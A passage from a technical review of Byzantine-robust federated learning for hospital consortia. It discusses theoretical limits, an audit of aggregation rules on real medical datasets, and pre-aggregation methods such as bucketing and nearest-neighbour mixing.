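where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss. L can't be smaller than μ, so this formula never gives a value below 1. It can therefore never show that six hospitals are safe against two malicious ones, even if the honest four have identical data.

The formula can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose four honest hospitals fit a single weight by least squares and agree on its best value, but one of them treats patients whose measurements are twice as large. Its gradient is then four times as large as the others'. The formula gives a B² of about 3.6, over the limit for one malicious hospital in five, but the true value is about 0.55, well under the limit.

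### Worst cases and actual federations

These limits describe what a rule can guarantee, and the error in a particular federation may be much smaller. In the five-hospital example, the error is zero if E is honest and the server averages the updates. The theorem only means that the server couldn't have verified this in advance.

Even without a guarantee, an operator who believes there is only a 1 per cent chance that any hospital is malicious has good reason to average all five updates. But the operator has to base that belief on something other than the updates, such as knowledge of the hospitals.

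Experiments by Allouah and colleagues partly match their theory. They gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each after a step that mixes every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which is the breakdown point that corresponds to B² = 2. The experiments tested only one attack on four rules, and another rule might have tolerated more malicious clients.

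On an easier task, they trained a least-squares model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. Training still worked, although 30 per cent of the clients were malicious. In a similar test with 20 honest clients, their theoretical guarantee was mathematically correct but became worthless once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, because the error it allowed was higher than the loss before training.

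Chen and colleagues' upper bound on κ, the robustness coefficient, is 84 times their lower bound. They describe the bounds as matching because both grow in the same way with n and f, but the constant factor still matters in a small federation. For six hospitals, one of them malicious, and f = 1, κ for the best rule could be anywhere from 0.25 to 21.

On real hospital data, the damage can be small even when the theory allows it to be large. Malkani found that when the largest of four hospitals in the heart disease dataset turned malicious, its attacks changed the median's accuracy by about 0.3 points on average compared with a run without that hospital, which was within the margin of error. The theory allows unlimited damage in a four-hospital federation if B² is 2 or more, so either B² was lower or the attacks weren't the worst possible.

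### Noise, imperfect rules and privacy

Later work has made the limits more precise. The breakdown point above is for the best conceivable rule, with κ = f/(n − 2f), and known rules usually have a higher κ. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that if κ is all that is known about a rule, the best possible guarantee is an error of order

κG² / (1 − κB²)

With six hospitals, one of them malicious, and B² = 0.5, the lowest possible κ is 0.25, which gives an error of about 0.29G². With κ = 1, the lowest value in the range given earlier for Multi-Krum, the error is 2G², seven times as much. The proof uses an artificial rule that errs as badly as κ permits, so a real rule with the same κ may do better.

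Ruan and colleagues also separated the error due to differences between clients from the error due to random batches. A client can reduce the batch error by sending a running average of its recent gradients, a technique called momentum. Ruan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 17 clients and no attacker. When labels were nearly even and each batch held one image, momentum made the robust rules perform about as well as ordinary training. When labels were very uneven and batches were larger, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than ordinary training.

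Taking several local steps per round has a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that extra local steps can reduce the error from random batches if the steps are small enough. The error from differences between clients' data remains, in proportion to the fraction of clients that are malicious.

Privacy protection adds a further cost. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied a server that must prevent outsiders from working out whether any one client's dataset took part in training. Servers usually do this by adding random noise to the model. For a fixed level of privacy, they proved that the unavoidable error has an extra term that grows roughly as

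dG² / (n − f)²

where d is the number of parameters. Moving from 5 honest hospitals out of 6 to 50 out of 60 makes this term 100 times smaller. The reason is that one hospital among five has a large influence on the model, so hiding its participation takes a lot of noise.

### When one model suits every hospital

Premise 4, that the right model depends on whether E is honest, can be false. The intercept-only model makes the same prediction for every patient, so including E's patients makes it less accurate for the other hospitals' patients. If the records also contained the symptoms and test results that explain why disease is more common at E, a flexible model could predict high risks for E's patients and low risks for A's. This model would be right for all five hospitals, and it would still be right for A to D if E were malicious. The server could return it without deciding whether to trust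 E.

In this case G = 0, because every honest hospital's gradient is zero at the best shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach that model despite malicious clients, provided B² is small enough. As the honest gradients shrink towards zero, a client that keeps pushing the model in another direction stands out more. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this to help with large neural networks, which often have enough parameters to fit all their training data. When they made a digit-recognition network wider, their estimate of B² fell.

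The condition on B² is strict, though. Their theorem requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. With one malicious hospital in five and c = 1, the limit is about 0.08. Later proofs allow larger values, but none can exceed the breakdown point, which is B² = 3 for the same federation.

The rare finding in the earlier example reaches that point even though G is zero. One value of the weight suits all the honest hospitals, because A, B and C have no patients whom it affects. For the same reason, they can't support E when D contradicts it. Xiang and colleagues note that malicious clients stand out when G = 0 if, for example, each honest client's data have only one best-fitting model. A hospital that has never seen a disease doesn't meet this condition, because models that recognise the disease in different ways can fit its data equally well. Flexibility therefore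 doesn't protect what the others could learn from a specialist hospital, which may be the main reason for including it.

Adding parameters also doesn't reduce the dissimilarity that arises when hospitals label the same image differently. In the earlier example of the borderline mammogram, the best shared prediction is 0.5, and the two hospitals still push by +0.5 and −0.5. If all their images were like this, the dissimilarity at the best shared model would be 0.25. If only a tenth of them were, it would be 0.0025, which is much smaller but not zero.

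A model that recognised which hospital each image came from could still fit both hospitals' labels. But only one hospital would have evidence about each labelling convention, so the same problem would arise as with the rare finding.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) separate these two difficulties for regression in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. They assume that inputs vary in the same way at every hospital, but that the true relation between inputs and labels may differ. In linear regression, changing the model then shifts every hospital's expected gradient equally, so disagreement grows only because of chance differences between their samples. B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new records that each hospital uses per round. With enough records, κB² therefore falls below 1, as required.

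The differences in the true relation still contribute an error proportional to κ times the average squared difference between hospitals, and no amount of data reduces it. Toso and colleagues' assumptions also exclude much of what makes hospital data difficult to handle. For example, a scanner that doubles every brightness changes how the inputs vary, and a hospital with 30 patients can't supply new records in every round.

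### Evidence that the updates don't contain

Premise 1 is the easiest to remove in practice. The server might hold some trusted records to test updates on, or the coordinators might confirm independently that E is a referral centre. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that score clients using clean data on the server, so their limits don't apply to those methods.

The evidence has to be something a malicious hospital couldn't fake. A report from E that 40 per cent of its patients have the disease doesn't help the server, because a malicious hospital would report the same figure. If an auditor confirms that E's records are real, the server can include E, and the right answer is 15 per cent, provided the other four hospitals are honest too.

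## What tests on real hospital data show

The proven limits cover the worst case, so measuring what happens in an actual federation requires data from real sites. Malkani, who published an audit in November 2026, knew of no earlier study that had tested every hospital as the attacker, or that had separated the harm caused by the attack itself from the harm of losing the attacker's honest data.

### How the audit worked

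Malkani tested eight rules on three FLamby datasets: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping.

| Dataset | Clients | Largest client's share | Smallest client's share | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% (199 patients) | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) | Logistic regression |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% (248 patients) | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) | Linear survival model |
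| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% (9,930 images) | Centre 5, 1.9% (351 images) | Linear layer on fixed image features |

Each dataset has its own score. Heart disease uses accuracy, averaged over the hospitals' test patients. Breast cancer uses the C-index, the percentage of patient pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died sooner. It counts only pairs from the same region whose records show who survived longer, and guessing scores 50. Skin lesions use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the eight lesion types so that a rare type counts as much as a common one. Guessing scores 12.5 on this measure.

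Malkani tested each rule both with all clients weighted equally and with clients weighted by their number of records. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, sent a shrunken and reversed copy of the honest average, or sent updates that stayed within the spread of honest ones. Malkani tested every client as the single attacker and, on the two datasets with six clients, all 15 possible pairs of attackers. Picking attackers at random would have made differences between hospitals hard to distinguish from chance variation.

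The audit took 54,214 training runs, usually with 20 random seeds per setting. The results also include 30,130 entries for combinations that can't work with so few clients, including every use of Bulyan. Malkani wrote down the rules for choosing the main settings before the main runs, but had to amend them twice because of the search for learning rates. As a check, the code reproduced FLamby's published accuracy of 74.8 per cent for heart disease.

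### The cost when every hospital is honest

In the runs below, the server allowed for one malicious client, but no client was malicious. Each cell gives the score with clients counted equally, then the score with clients weighted by their number of records.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 82.6 | 49.6 / 54.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 73.8 | 79.2 / 80.5 | 44.3 / 48.9 |
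| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 74.3 | 80.5 / 80.7 | 46.5 / 48.8 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 74.5 | 79.7 / 81.1 | 44.2 / 49.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 74.7 | 81.9 / 82.5 | 49.4 / 54.6 |
| Multi-Krum | Invalid | 81.2 / 81.8 | 48.0 / 52.7 |
| Krum (ignores weights) | Invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Krum reduced performance by far the most. On the breast cancer data, it selected the update from Canada, the region with the fewest patients, in about 73 per cent of rounds, 4.4 times as often as if it had chosen evenly among regions. The median and the geometric median lost about 5 points on skin lesions and 2 to 3 on breast cancer. Centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on both datasets.

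On the heart disease data, three of the robust rules beat the unweighted average. The unweighted average gives Switzerland's 30 patients a quarter of the influence, so a rule that discounts Switzerland moves the result towards the weighted average, which scored 74.3. This probably explains most of the gain, because the best robust rule beat the weighted average by only 0.4 points.

Weighting each hospital by its number of records raised the plain average's score on all three datasets, but some hospitals did worse. On the heart disease dataset, the lowest score at any hospital fell from 66.6 per cent (Hungary) to 63.0 per cent (the Veterans Affairs hospital). Under the weighted median, Switzerland had no influence, and the lowest score was 58.8 per cent.

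### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani measured each client's relative influence, which is its actual share of the combined update divided by its share under plain averaging. A value of 1 means the rule leaves the client's share unchanged, and 0 means the client contributes nothing to the combined update.

On heart disease, the smallest hospital, Switzerland, lost the most influence. Its relative influence was between 0.49 and 0.66 under the unweighted rules. On skin lesions, the largest client, Centre 0, lost influence instead. Its relative influence was 0.48 under the median and 0.43 under the geometric median, so a centre with more than half of the images had only 7 or 8 per cent of the influence. The smallest centre's influence rose to about 1.6 times its normal share, and accuracy on its own images rose from 76.6 per cent under averaging to 91.3 per cent under the geometric median.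 On breast cancer, the second and third largest regions, West and South, lost the most influence.

The distance between a client's update and the others explains these results better than the client's size. For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, the rank correlation between distance and influence was between −0.49 and −1.00 on every dataset. The correlation between size and influence was positive on heart disease and negative on the other two. With six clients, though, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.89 to pass the usual significance test, and none of the correlations with size did. The influence figures themselves are firmer evidence, and they show that a server can't protect the discounted hospital by assuming it will be small.

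Multi-Krum did more harm to individual clients. On skin lesions, it dropped centre 3 in every round, even though that centre was honest and held 1,807 training images. Compared with averaging, the overall score fell by only 1.6 points, but the score at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8 to 36.8.

### How weighting can hand one hospital control

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values, adds up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and stops at the value where the total passes 50 per cent. The five pushes in the earlier example were −0.05, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and +0.30. If E has 49 per cent of the records and the others have 12.75 per cent each, the total passes 50 per cent at D, so the result is +0.02. If E has 53.4 per cent and the others have 11.65 per cent each, the total after D is only 46.6 per cent, so the result is E's value, whether that is +0.30 or 300.

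Centre 0 holds 53.4 per cent of the skin lesion images, which puts it in E's position. The weighted geometric median has the same weakness, because a client with more than half the weight determines the result alone. Both rules did harm even when centre 0 was honest. Accuracy at centre 1 was 74.3 per cent under weighted averaging and 43.1 per cent under the weighted median. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving the federation, whereas under other rules a centre could lose as much as 42 points by leaving.

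When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median's score fell to about 12, no better than guessing. The score did not fall when two of the other five centres attacked together, because their updates had never affected the median.

Weighted centred clipping fails when centre 0 attacks, although it doesn't give centre 0 full control while everyone is honest. If every update lies further than the radius τ from the reference point, the attacker pulls that point by 0.534τ and the honest centres can pull it back by at most 0.466τ, so it moves towards the attacker at each step.

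A hospital can also end up with more than half of the records because another one leaves. No hospital in the heart disease data holds half, but Hungary would hold 59.9 per cent if Cleveland left, and Cleveland would hold 63.4 per cent if Hungary left. Weighting also did harm when the attacker held well under half of the data. Northeast has 28.6 per cent of the breast cancer patients, and when it attacked, weighting raised the damage under the geometric median from 6.9 to 14.5 points.

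Malkani therefore recommends choosing or trimming the updates without regard to hospital size, then weighting only those that remain. With this approach on skin lesions, the weighted trimmed mean lost 3.0 points under centre 0's attacks and weighted Multi-Krum lost 1.7. This still relies on hospitals reporting their sizes truthfully, which Malkani assumed. *FedSECA*, a defence for small federations, doesn't depend on reported sizes because it weights all clients equally, as FLAME does.

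### Separating an attack from an absence

With one attacker, the plain unweighted average lost 6.6 points on heart disease, 8.8 on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions, averaged over the attacks and the clients that carried them out. The robust rules cut the loss to between 1.5 and 2.9 points on breast cancer and between 2.2 and 5.5 on skin lesions. They hardly helped on heart disease, where the unweighted rules ended between 64.1 and 65.0 per cent, compared with 64.3 for the plain average.

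These figures combine the damage from the attack with the loss of the attacker's honest updates. Malkani used the leave-out controls to separate the two:

total change = (control − clean run) + (attacked run − control)

In the control runs, the absent hospital still drew its random batches but did not train on them, so the remaining hospitals trained on the same records in the same order as in the other runs. The table shows the changes, in points, when the largest client attacked.

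| Rule | Cleveland absent | Cleveland's attacks | Centre 0 absent | Centre 0's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Plain average, weighted | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | −20.6 | +6.0 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
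| Centred clipping, weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Multi-Krum | Invalid | Invalid | −13.5 | +2.0 |

When Cleveland attacked, the median lost almost 19 points. The control shows that Cleveland's absence alone accounted for a loss of 19.1 points. The attacks themselves made a difference of +0.3 points, which was within the margin of error, so the total loss is not evidence that the defence failed.

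Malkani calls the median's first loss, of 19.1 points, honest data loss, but not all of it comes from the missing records. The weighted average lost only 1.9 points without the same hospital, Cleveland. When Cleveland is removed, the median keeps one of three values for each parameter and counts Switzerland's 30 patients as heavily as Hungary's 172. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from how the median uses the remaining hospitals. The harm done by the defence was large enough to cancel its benefit, as the median fell by 18.8 points in total and the unweighted average by 15.4.

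The control also has one fewer update than the attacked run, which may explain why some attacks seem to help. The trimmed mean averages two values for each parameter when it has four updates but keeps only one when it has three, so the attacked run may use more honest information than the control. Multi-Krum's gain has a similar cause. When it rejected centre 0's poisoned update, it instead kept the update from centre 3, which it normally drops.

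On skin lesions, the defences did help. Subtracting both losses from the clean scores leaves centred clipping and Multi-Krum at about 36, the unweighted average at about 31 and the weighted average at about 21. A second attacker weakened the protection. On breast cancer, the median lost 3.6 points when Northeast attacked alone and 11.8 when it attacked with another region.

### A mild attack that hurt one hospital

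The attack that did the least damage on average in the heart disease data, "a little is enough", was also the most misleading. It shifts each parameter slightly to one side of the honest average, within the normal spread. The usual formula for the size of the shift depends on the number of clients, and for one attacker among four or six it gives zero. The attacker would then send the exact honest average, which isn't an attack, so Malkani left those runs out of the averaged results and added a version with a fixed shift of one standard deviation. The tests of FedSECA used about the same shift for the same reason.

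Under plain averaging, the fixed version barely changed the score of the worst-served honest hospital (−0.3 points, with a margin of 0.4). That score fell by 9.5 points under the median and by 10.0 points under the weighted median.

A median can be more sensitive to an attack than an average. Suppose, for example, that three honest hospitals send −1, 0 and +1. Their average and median are both 0, and their standard deviation is 0.82. An attacker then sends −0.82. The average becomes −0.20, but the median becomes −0.41, the midpoint of −0.82 and 0. The attacker has moved the median twice as far as the average with a value inside the honest range. A server that monitored only the overall score would probably miss the resulting harm to one hospital.

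### How far the audit's results carry

All three models are linear. For skin lesions, Malkani kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only its last layer, which made 27,620 runs on that dataset feasible. Training the whole network in the usual way scored 61.5, compared with 54.8 for the weighted average in the audit. A larger model can fit unusual patients in more ways and also gives an attacker more parameters to alter.

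The breast cancer results are the weakest. The test set contains only 32 deaths, including one in Canada, two in Europe and four in the South. Under the median, the South lost 14 to 17 points whenever certain other regions carried out the mild attack, but Malkani declined to treat this as a finding because it rests on so few deaths.

The margins of error cover only chance variation between repeated runs. Three datasets are too few to show how much the results would change with other hospitals. Some of the clients are regions or imaging systems rather than separate hospitals. These are still natural splits, because the differences between clients arose in practice, but only the heart disease data match the usual case of a few hospitals working together.

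### Other tests on medical data

FedSECA's tests used the same six-way split of the skin lesion data and trained a full image network, so they provide a partial check on the audit. FedSECA works like a vote on each parameter:

1. The server counts how many clients want to raise the parameter and how many want to lower it. Votes count for more when a client's signs generally agree with those of the other clients.
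2. It limits the length of each update and the size of each value, using medians, and discards the smallest 90 per cent of each client's values.
3. It averages only the values whose sign matches the winning one.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. Two of the six clients were malicious in the attacked runs. Alkhunaizi and colleagues presented outlier suppression in 2022 at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. The method scores each update by how unusual its distances from the others are. Huber aggregation treats nearby updates like an average and distant ones like a geometric median.

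| Rule | No attack | Average of seven attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Geometric median | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Huber aggregation | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| FedSECA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Outlier suppression (2022) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Krum | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

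The first column agrees well with the audit. Without an attack, centred clipping again didn't reduce performance, the trimmed mean reduced it a little, the geometric median reduced it more, and Krum was by far the worst. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on Malkani's use of linear models.

The results agree less well for runs with attackers. Malkani judged unweighted centred clipping the best overall compromise, but it collapsed under the strongest attacks in the FedSECA tests. Those tests had two attackers and included stronger attacks than Malkani's, and the clipping radius may have suited the data less well. A recommendation based on one set of attacks may not hold for another.

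Outlier suppression was designed for medical images, yet it lost 0.28 with no attacker present. FedSECA lost 0.26, and was the only method that never fell below 0.45 under attack. FedSECA's designers think it may remove small updates that a model needs to tell similar lesions apart. On these averages, FedSECA is a better choice than plain averaging only if an attack by two of the six centres is more than about 67 per cent likely. That calculation treats every lost point as equally serious. A collapse is worse than the number of points lost suggests, but staff could easily notice it and stop the training. The results have no margins of error. They also have no breakdown by centre, so they don't show which patients are affected by FedSECA's lower score when there is no attack.

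Most other recent defences proposed for hospitals have been tested only on simulated hospitals. *OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) combines six measures of each update into a trust score. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI* (Badidi and Elharrouss) weights sites by a trust score that carries over from round to round. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) screens updates for anomalies before applying a robust rule.

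| Test | Data | Clients | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malkani | Heart disease, breast cancer, skin lesions | 4, 6 and 6 | Natural |
| *FedSECA* | Skin lesions, plus two non-medical image sets | 6 for skin lesions | Natural for skin lesions |
| Karami and colleagues | 6,983 computer-generated brain scans, plus digits and photographs | 10 | Simulated |
| Badidi and Elharrouss | Everyday photographs and Shakespeare's text | 100, with 10 per round | Simulated |
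| Alruwaili and Moulahi | 569 breast tumour samples | 10 in the main tests | Simulated |

Karami and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 95.0 per cent on the brain scans under five attacks, with uneven labels (α = 0.5) and three malicious clients out of ten. Their earlier defence, FLGuard, reached 93.4 per cent. They also reported beating FLAME by about 4 points, but the FLAME they cite is a system for training across several devices, not the backdoor defence of the same name by Nguyen and colleagues.

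Their most useful result for hospitals is that a fixed cut-off can reject honest clients along with malicious ones. When the server used a cut-off on the brain scans instead of gradual weights, only 43 to 75 per cent of the clients it flagged were malicious, depending on the attack. A server would get the lower figure by catching all three attackers and rejecting four of the seven honest clients. Karami and colleagues therefore prefer gradual weights, but they don't report what weight each honest client received.

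Badidi and Elharrouss used a very simple model, which reached only 38.9 per cent accuracy on the photographs without an attack. When 30 per cent of sites sent reversed and enlarged updates, accuracy was 33.4 per cent with trust weighting, 30.0 per cent with the median and 5.4 per cent with plain averaging.

Their trust score could also work against a specialist hospital, because it penalises sites that report a mix of labels different from the overall mix. In the five-hospital example, the overall disease rate is 15 per cent. With the experiment's settings, E, with a rate of 40 per cent, would lose about 0.04 more trust than D, with a rate of 12 per cent. That is about two-fifths of the gap between honest and malicious sites at the end of the photograph test, when their average trust scores were 0.64 and 0.54. A malicious hospital could avoid the penalty by reporting the overall mix.

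The results from Alruwaili and Moulahi are much weaker evidence. Their test set had 86 samples, so one patient can change a score by more than a percentage point. They also describe their detection scores as "expected" and say they adjusted the attack success rates to "scientifically realistic values", so neither set of numbers measures how well the defence works.

### What a credible test has to report

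*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences. About 30 per cent of the papers used only MNIST, half used i.i.d. data, and 40 per cent relied on simple attacks. Only 4 per cent evaluated the model separately for each client.

The choice of dataset and how it is split between clients can change the conclusion. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, a model trained with a trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50 on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that deviate. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and on a set of clothing images, but none on handwriting data split naturally, by writer.

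Uneven data can weaken a defence even when it barely affects accuracy in a test without an attacker. On the clothing images, making the data less even by lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88 to 86 per cent without an attack, and from 80 to 59 per cent under attack.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that many studies exaggerate the danger by assuming unrealistically powerful attackers. Their argument is about phones. If a server picks 10 of 100 phones each round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to be almost sure that at least four of those picked are theirs. The same assumptions can be realistic for hospitals, because there are few of them and they can all take part in every round.

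Chen, Zhao and colleagues' objection to assuming that attackers see everyone else's updates is more relevant, because a hospital normally receives only the shared model. But if the server uses a plain average, a hospital can work out the average of the others' last updates by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the model. They also advise against judging an attack by the last round alone, since its effect can change sharply from one round to the next. They average the effect over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it varies.

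In their survey of 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning, only three listed a robust rule. All three offered Krum, which reduced performance the most in both tests on the skin lesion data when there was no attack. Two also offered Bulyan, which can't run with only six clients.

For a federation of hospitals, these critiques and Malkani's results suggest that a test should report at least the following:

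- which sites took part, how many records each one had, and whether the clients were real sites or simulated
- the score with the defence switched on and no attacker
- a control run without the attacking hospital, with each hospital taking a turn as the attacker
- the results of attacks designed to get past the particular defence
- accuracy at each hospital and for each disease or class
- how often the server rejected each honest hospital's updates, or how far it reduced their influence

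Malkani's audit covers most of this list, but its attacks weren't tailored to each rule. FedSECA's tests used stronger attacks on a natural split and reported the clean score, but they had no leave-out controls or results for individual centres.

A single false rejection rate for the whole federation isn't enough to tell whether one hospital is being excluded. With six clients and f = 1, Multi-Krum drops one update per round, so when every client is honest the overall rate is always one in six, or 17 per cent. On the skin lesion data, the server rejected centre 3's update in every round, so the model never learned from that centre's patients. On the breast cancer data, West's relative influence of 0.58 implies that the server rejected its update in about half of the rounds and that the other rejections were spread among the remaining regions.

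## Reducing the differences before comparing updates

The rules tested so far discount whichever hospital's update lies furthest from the others. Several methods keep those rules but first make the honest updates more alike. Other methods compare each hospital only with similar hospitals. None of these methods can overcome the limit on what can be learned from updates alone, but existing rules often fall short of that limit, so there is room for improvement.

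### Averaging in random groups

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, adds two steps before an existing rule:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups of s, called buckets, and averages each one. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Bucketing works well when no single hospital is typical. In the earlier example, where three of five hospitals send +1 and two send −1, the average is +0.2 but the median is +1. With s = 2, there are 15 ways to divide the five hospitals into two pairs and one left alone. The median of the three bucket averages is 0 in 12 of them and +1 in the other three. Over many rounds, this median therefore averages +0.2, the same as the average of the five updates.

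Bucketing does almost nothing for a lone specialist. In the main example, the pushes are −0.05, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and +0.30, the last from the referral centre, E. However the server groups them, E's bucket has the highest average of the three, so the median is never that bucket's average. Over the 15 possible groupings, the median averages +0.002, compared with 0 without bucketing and a correct answer of +0.05. The model's prediction would stay around 10.2 per cent when it should be 15 per cent.

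Averaging s updates per bucket divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one malicious update corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so the share of corrupted inputs can rise by a factor of s. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and s = 2, the server has 13 bucket averages, of which up to five (38 per cent) are corrupted, compared with 20 per cent of the original updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that pairing updates can lower a rule's breakdown point from a half to a quarter.

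Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest bucket size s that keeps the share of bad buckets within the rule's tolerance. Their proof for Krum covers only shares below a quarter, so if one client in five is malicious, s is 1 and the updates are not bucketed.

They used s = 2 to repeat both their test with rare digits and no attacker and their test of the mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest one. The table shows accuracy on the non-i.i.d. data.

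| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

With bucketing, the median gained 15 points without an attacker because the model could learn the rarer digits. Even so, no rule beat plain averaging by more than 0.01 points in either test. Bucketing made the defences lose far fewer points, but Krum still lost more than five without an attacker.

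Those tests had at least 20 clients. Malkani notes that bucketing needs more than 2f buckets, where f is the number of malicious clients, which rules it out for many hospital federations. Four hospitals grouped in pairs make only two buckets, and one malicious hospital corrupts one of them. The median of two values is their average, so the server is effectively using plain averaging and the attacker can choose the result.

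Grouping six hospitals into pairs gives three buckets, which is enough for the median to withstand one malicious hospital. Krum needs five inputs to do the same, so it would require at least nine hospitals. If two of the six hospitals are malicious, they land in different buckets in four rounds out of five on average, corrupting two of the three averages.

### Mixing each update with its neighbours

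Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the random groups with nearest neighbours. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. With five hospitals and f = 1, the server averages each update with its three nearest neighbours.

| Hospital | Push | Averaged with | Mixed push |
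|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | B, C, D | −0.0125 |
| B | −0.02 | A, C, D | −0.0125 |
| C | 0 | A, B, D | −0.0125 |
| D | +0.02 | A, B, C | −0.0125 |
| E | +0.30 | B, C, D | +0.075 |

Mixing reduces the variance of the five pushes from 0.016 to 0.0012, mainly by leaving E out of the other four averages. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum now all return −0.0125, which is further from the correct +0.05 than the median was without mixing. After many rounds, the model predicts 8.75 per cent instead of 10.

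Mixing gives a better result when E is not the only referral centre. Suppose a sixth hospital, F, is also a referral centre and also pushes by +0.30. With f = 1, the server averages each update with four others, so the averages for A, B, C and D must each include one of the referral centres. Their mixed pushes rise to +0.05, and E's and F's become +0.12. The median is then +0.05, compared with +0.01 without mixing, and the model settles at 15 per cent instead of 11, which is closer to the correct answer of about 19 per cent for the six hospitals.

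This gain depends on the server assuming that only one hospital is malicious. If it assumes two (f = 2), A to D again have enough neighbours without E or F, and the median returns to −0.0125. A server that guards against two colluding hospitals will therefore also discount two honest referral centres.

Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

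8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1)

A lower coefficient is better. With 100 clients and f = 1, a κ of 1 falls to about 0.16 or less. With five hospitals and f = 1, the formula gives 2(κ + 1), which is always higher than the original κ, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. It can guarantee one only when n is greater than 9f, which requires at least ten hospitals in total if one is malicious. Mixing may still help a smaller federation, but the proof doesn't show it.

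The experiments used 17 clients, four of them malicious, and handwritten digits with labels divided very unevenly among the clients (α = 0.1). The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
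| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing greatly improved every rule's worst case, while bucketing worsened the geometric median's. For some attacks, though, mixing wasn't the best choice. Under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92.0 per cent alone and 81.3 per cent with mixing. When attackers reversed their updates, it reached 91.3 per cent with bucketing and 86.3 per cent with mixing.

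All these figures are the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so they overstate how well every method performs. Ordinary training with no malicious clients reached 98.0 per cent.

It is harder to tell how much mixing harms the model when every client is honest. *ProDiGy* reports results for mixing without an attacker, on photographs divided very unevenly among ten clients. But in one such test the trimmed mean and the geometric median both scored exactly 60.43 per cent, and in another both scored 56.92. The server had probably set f to 0, which makes mixing average all the updates, so that every rule returns the plain average. If so, the tests don't measure what a hospital federation would lose by leaving the defence switched on.

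### Momentum and gradient splitting

With client momentum, each hospital sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. If m is the running average and g is the new gradient, the hospital computes

new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × g

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients, which removes much of the noise from random batches. For batches of 32 patients, it cuts the typical error in E's disease rate from about 9 percentage points to about 2.

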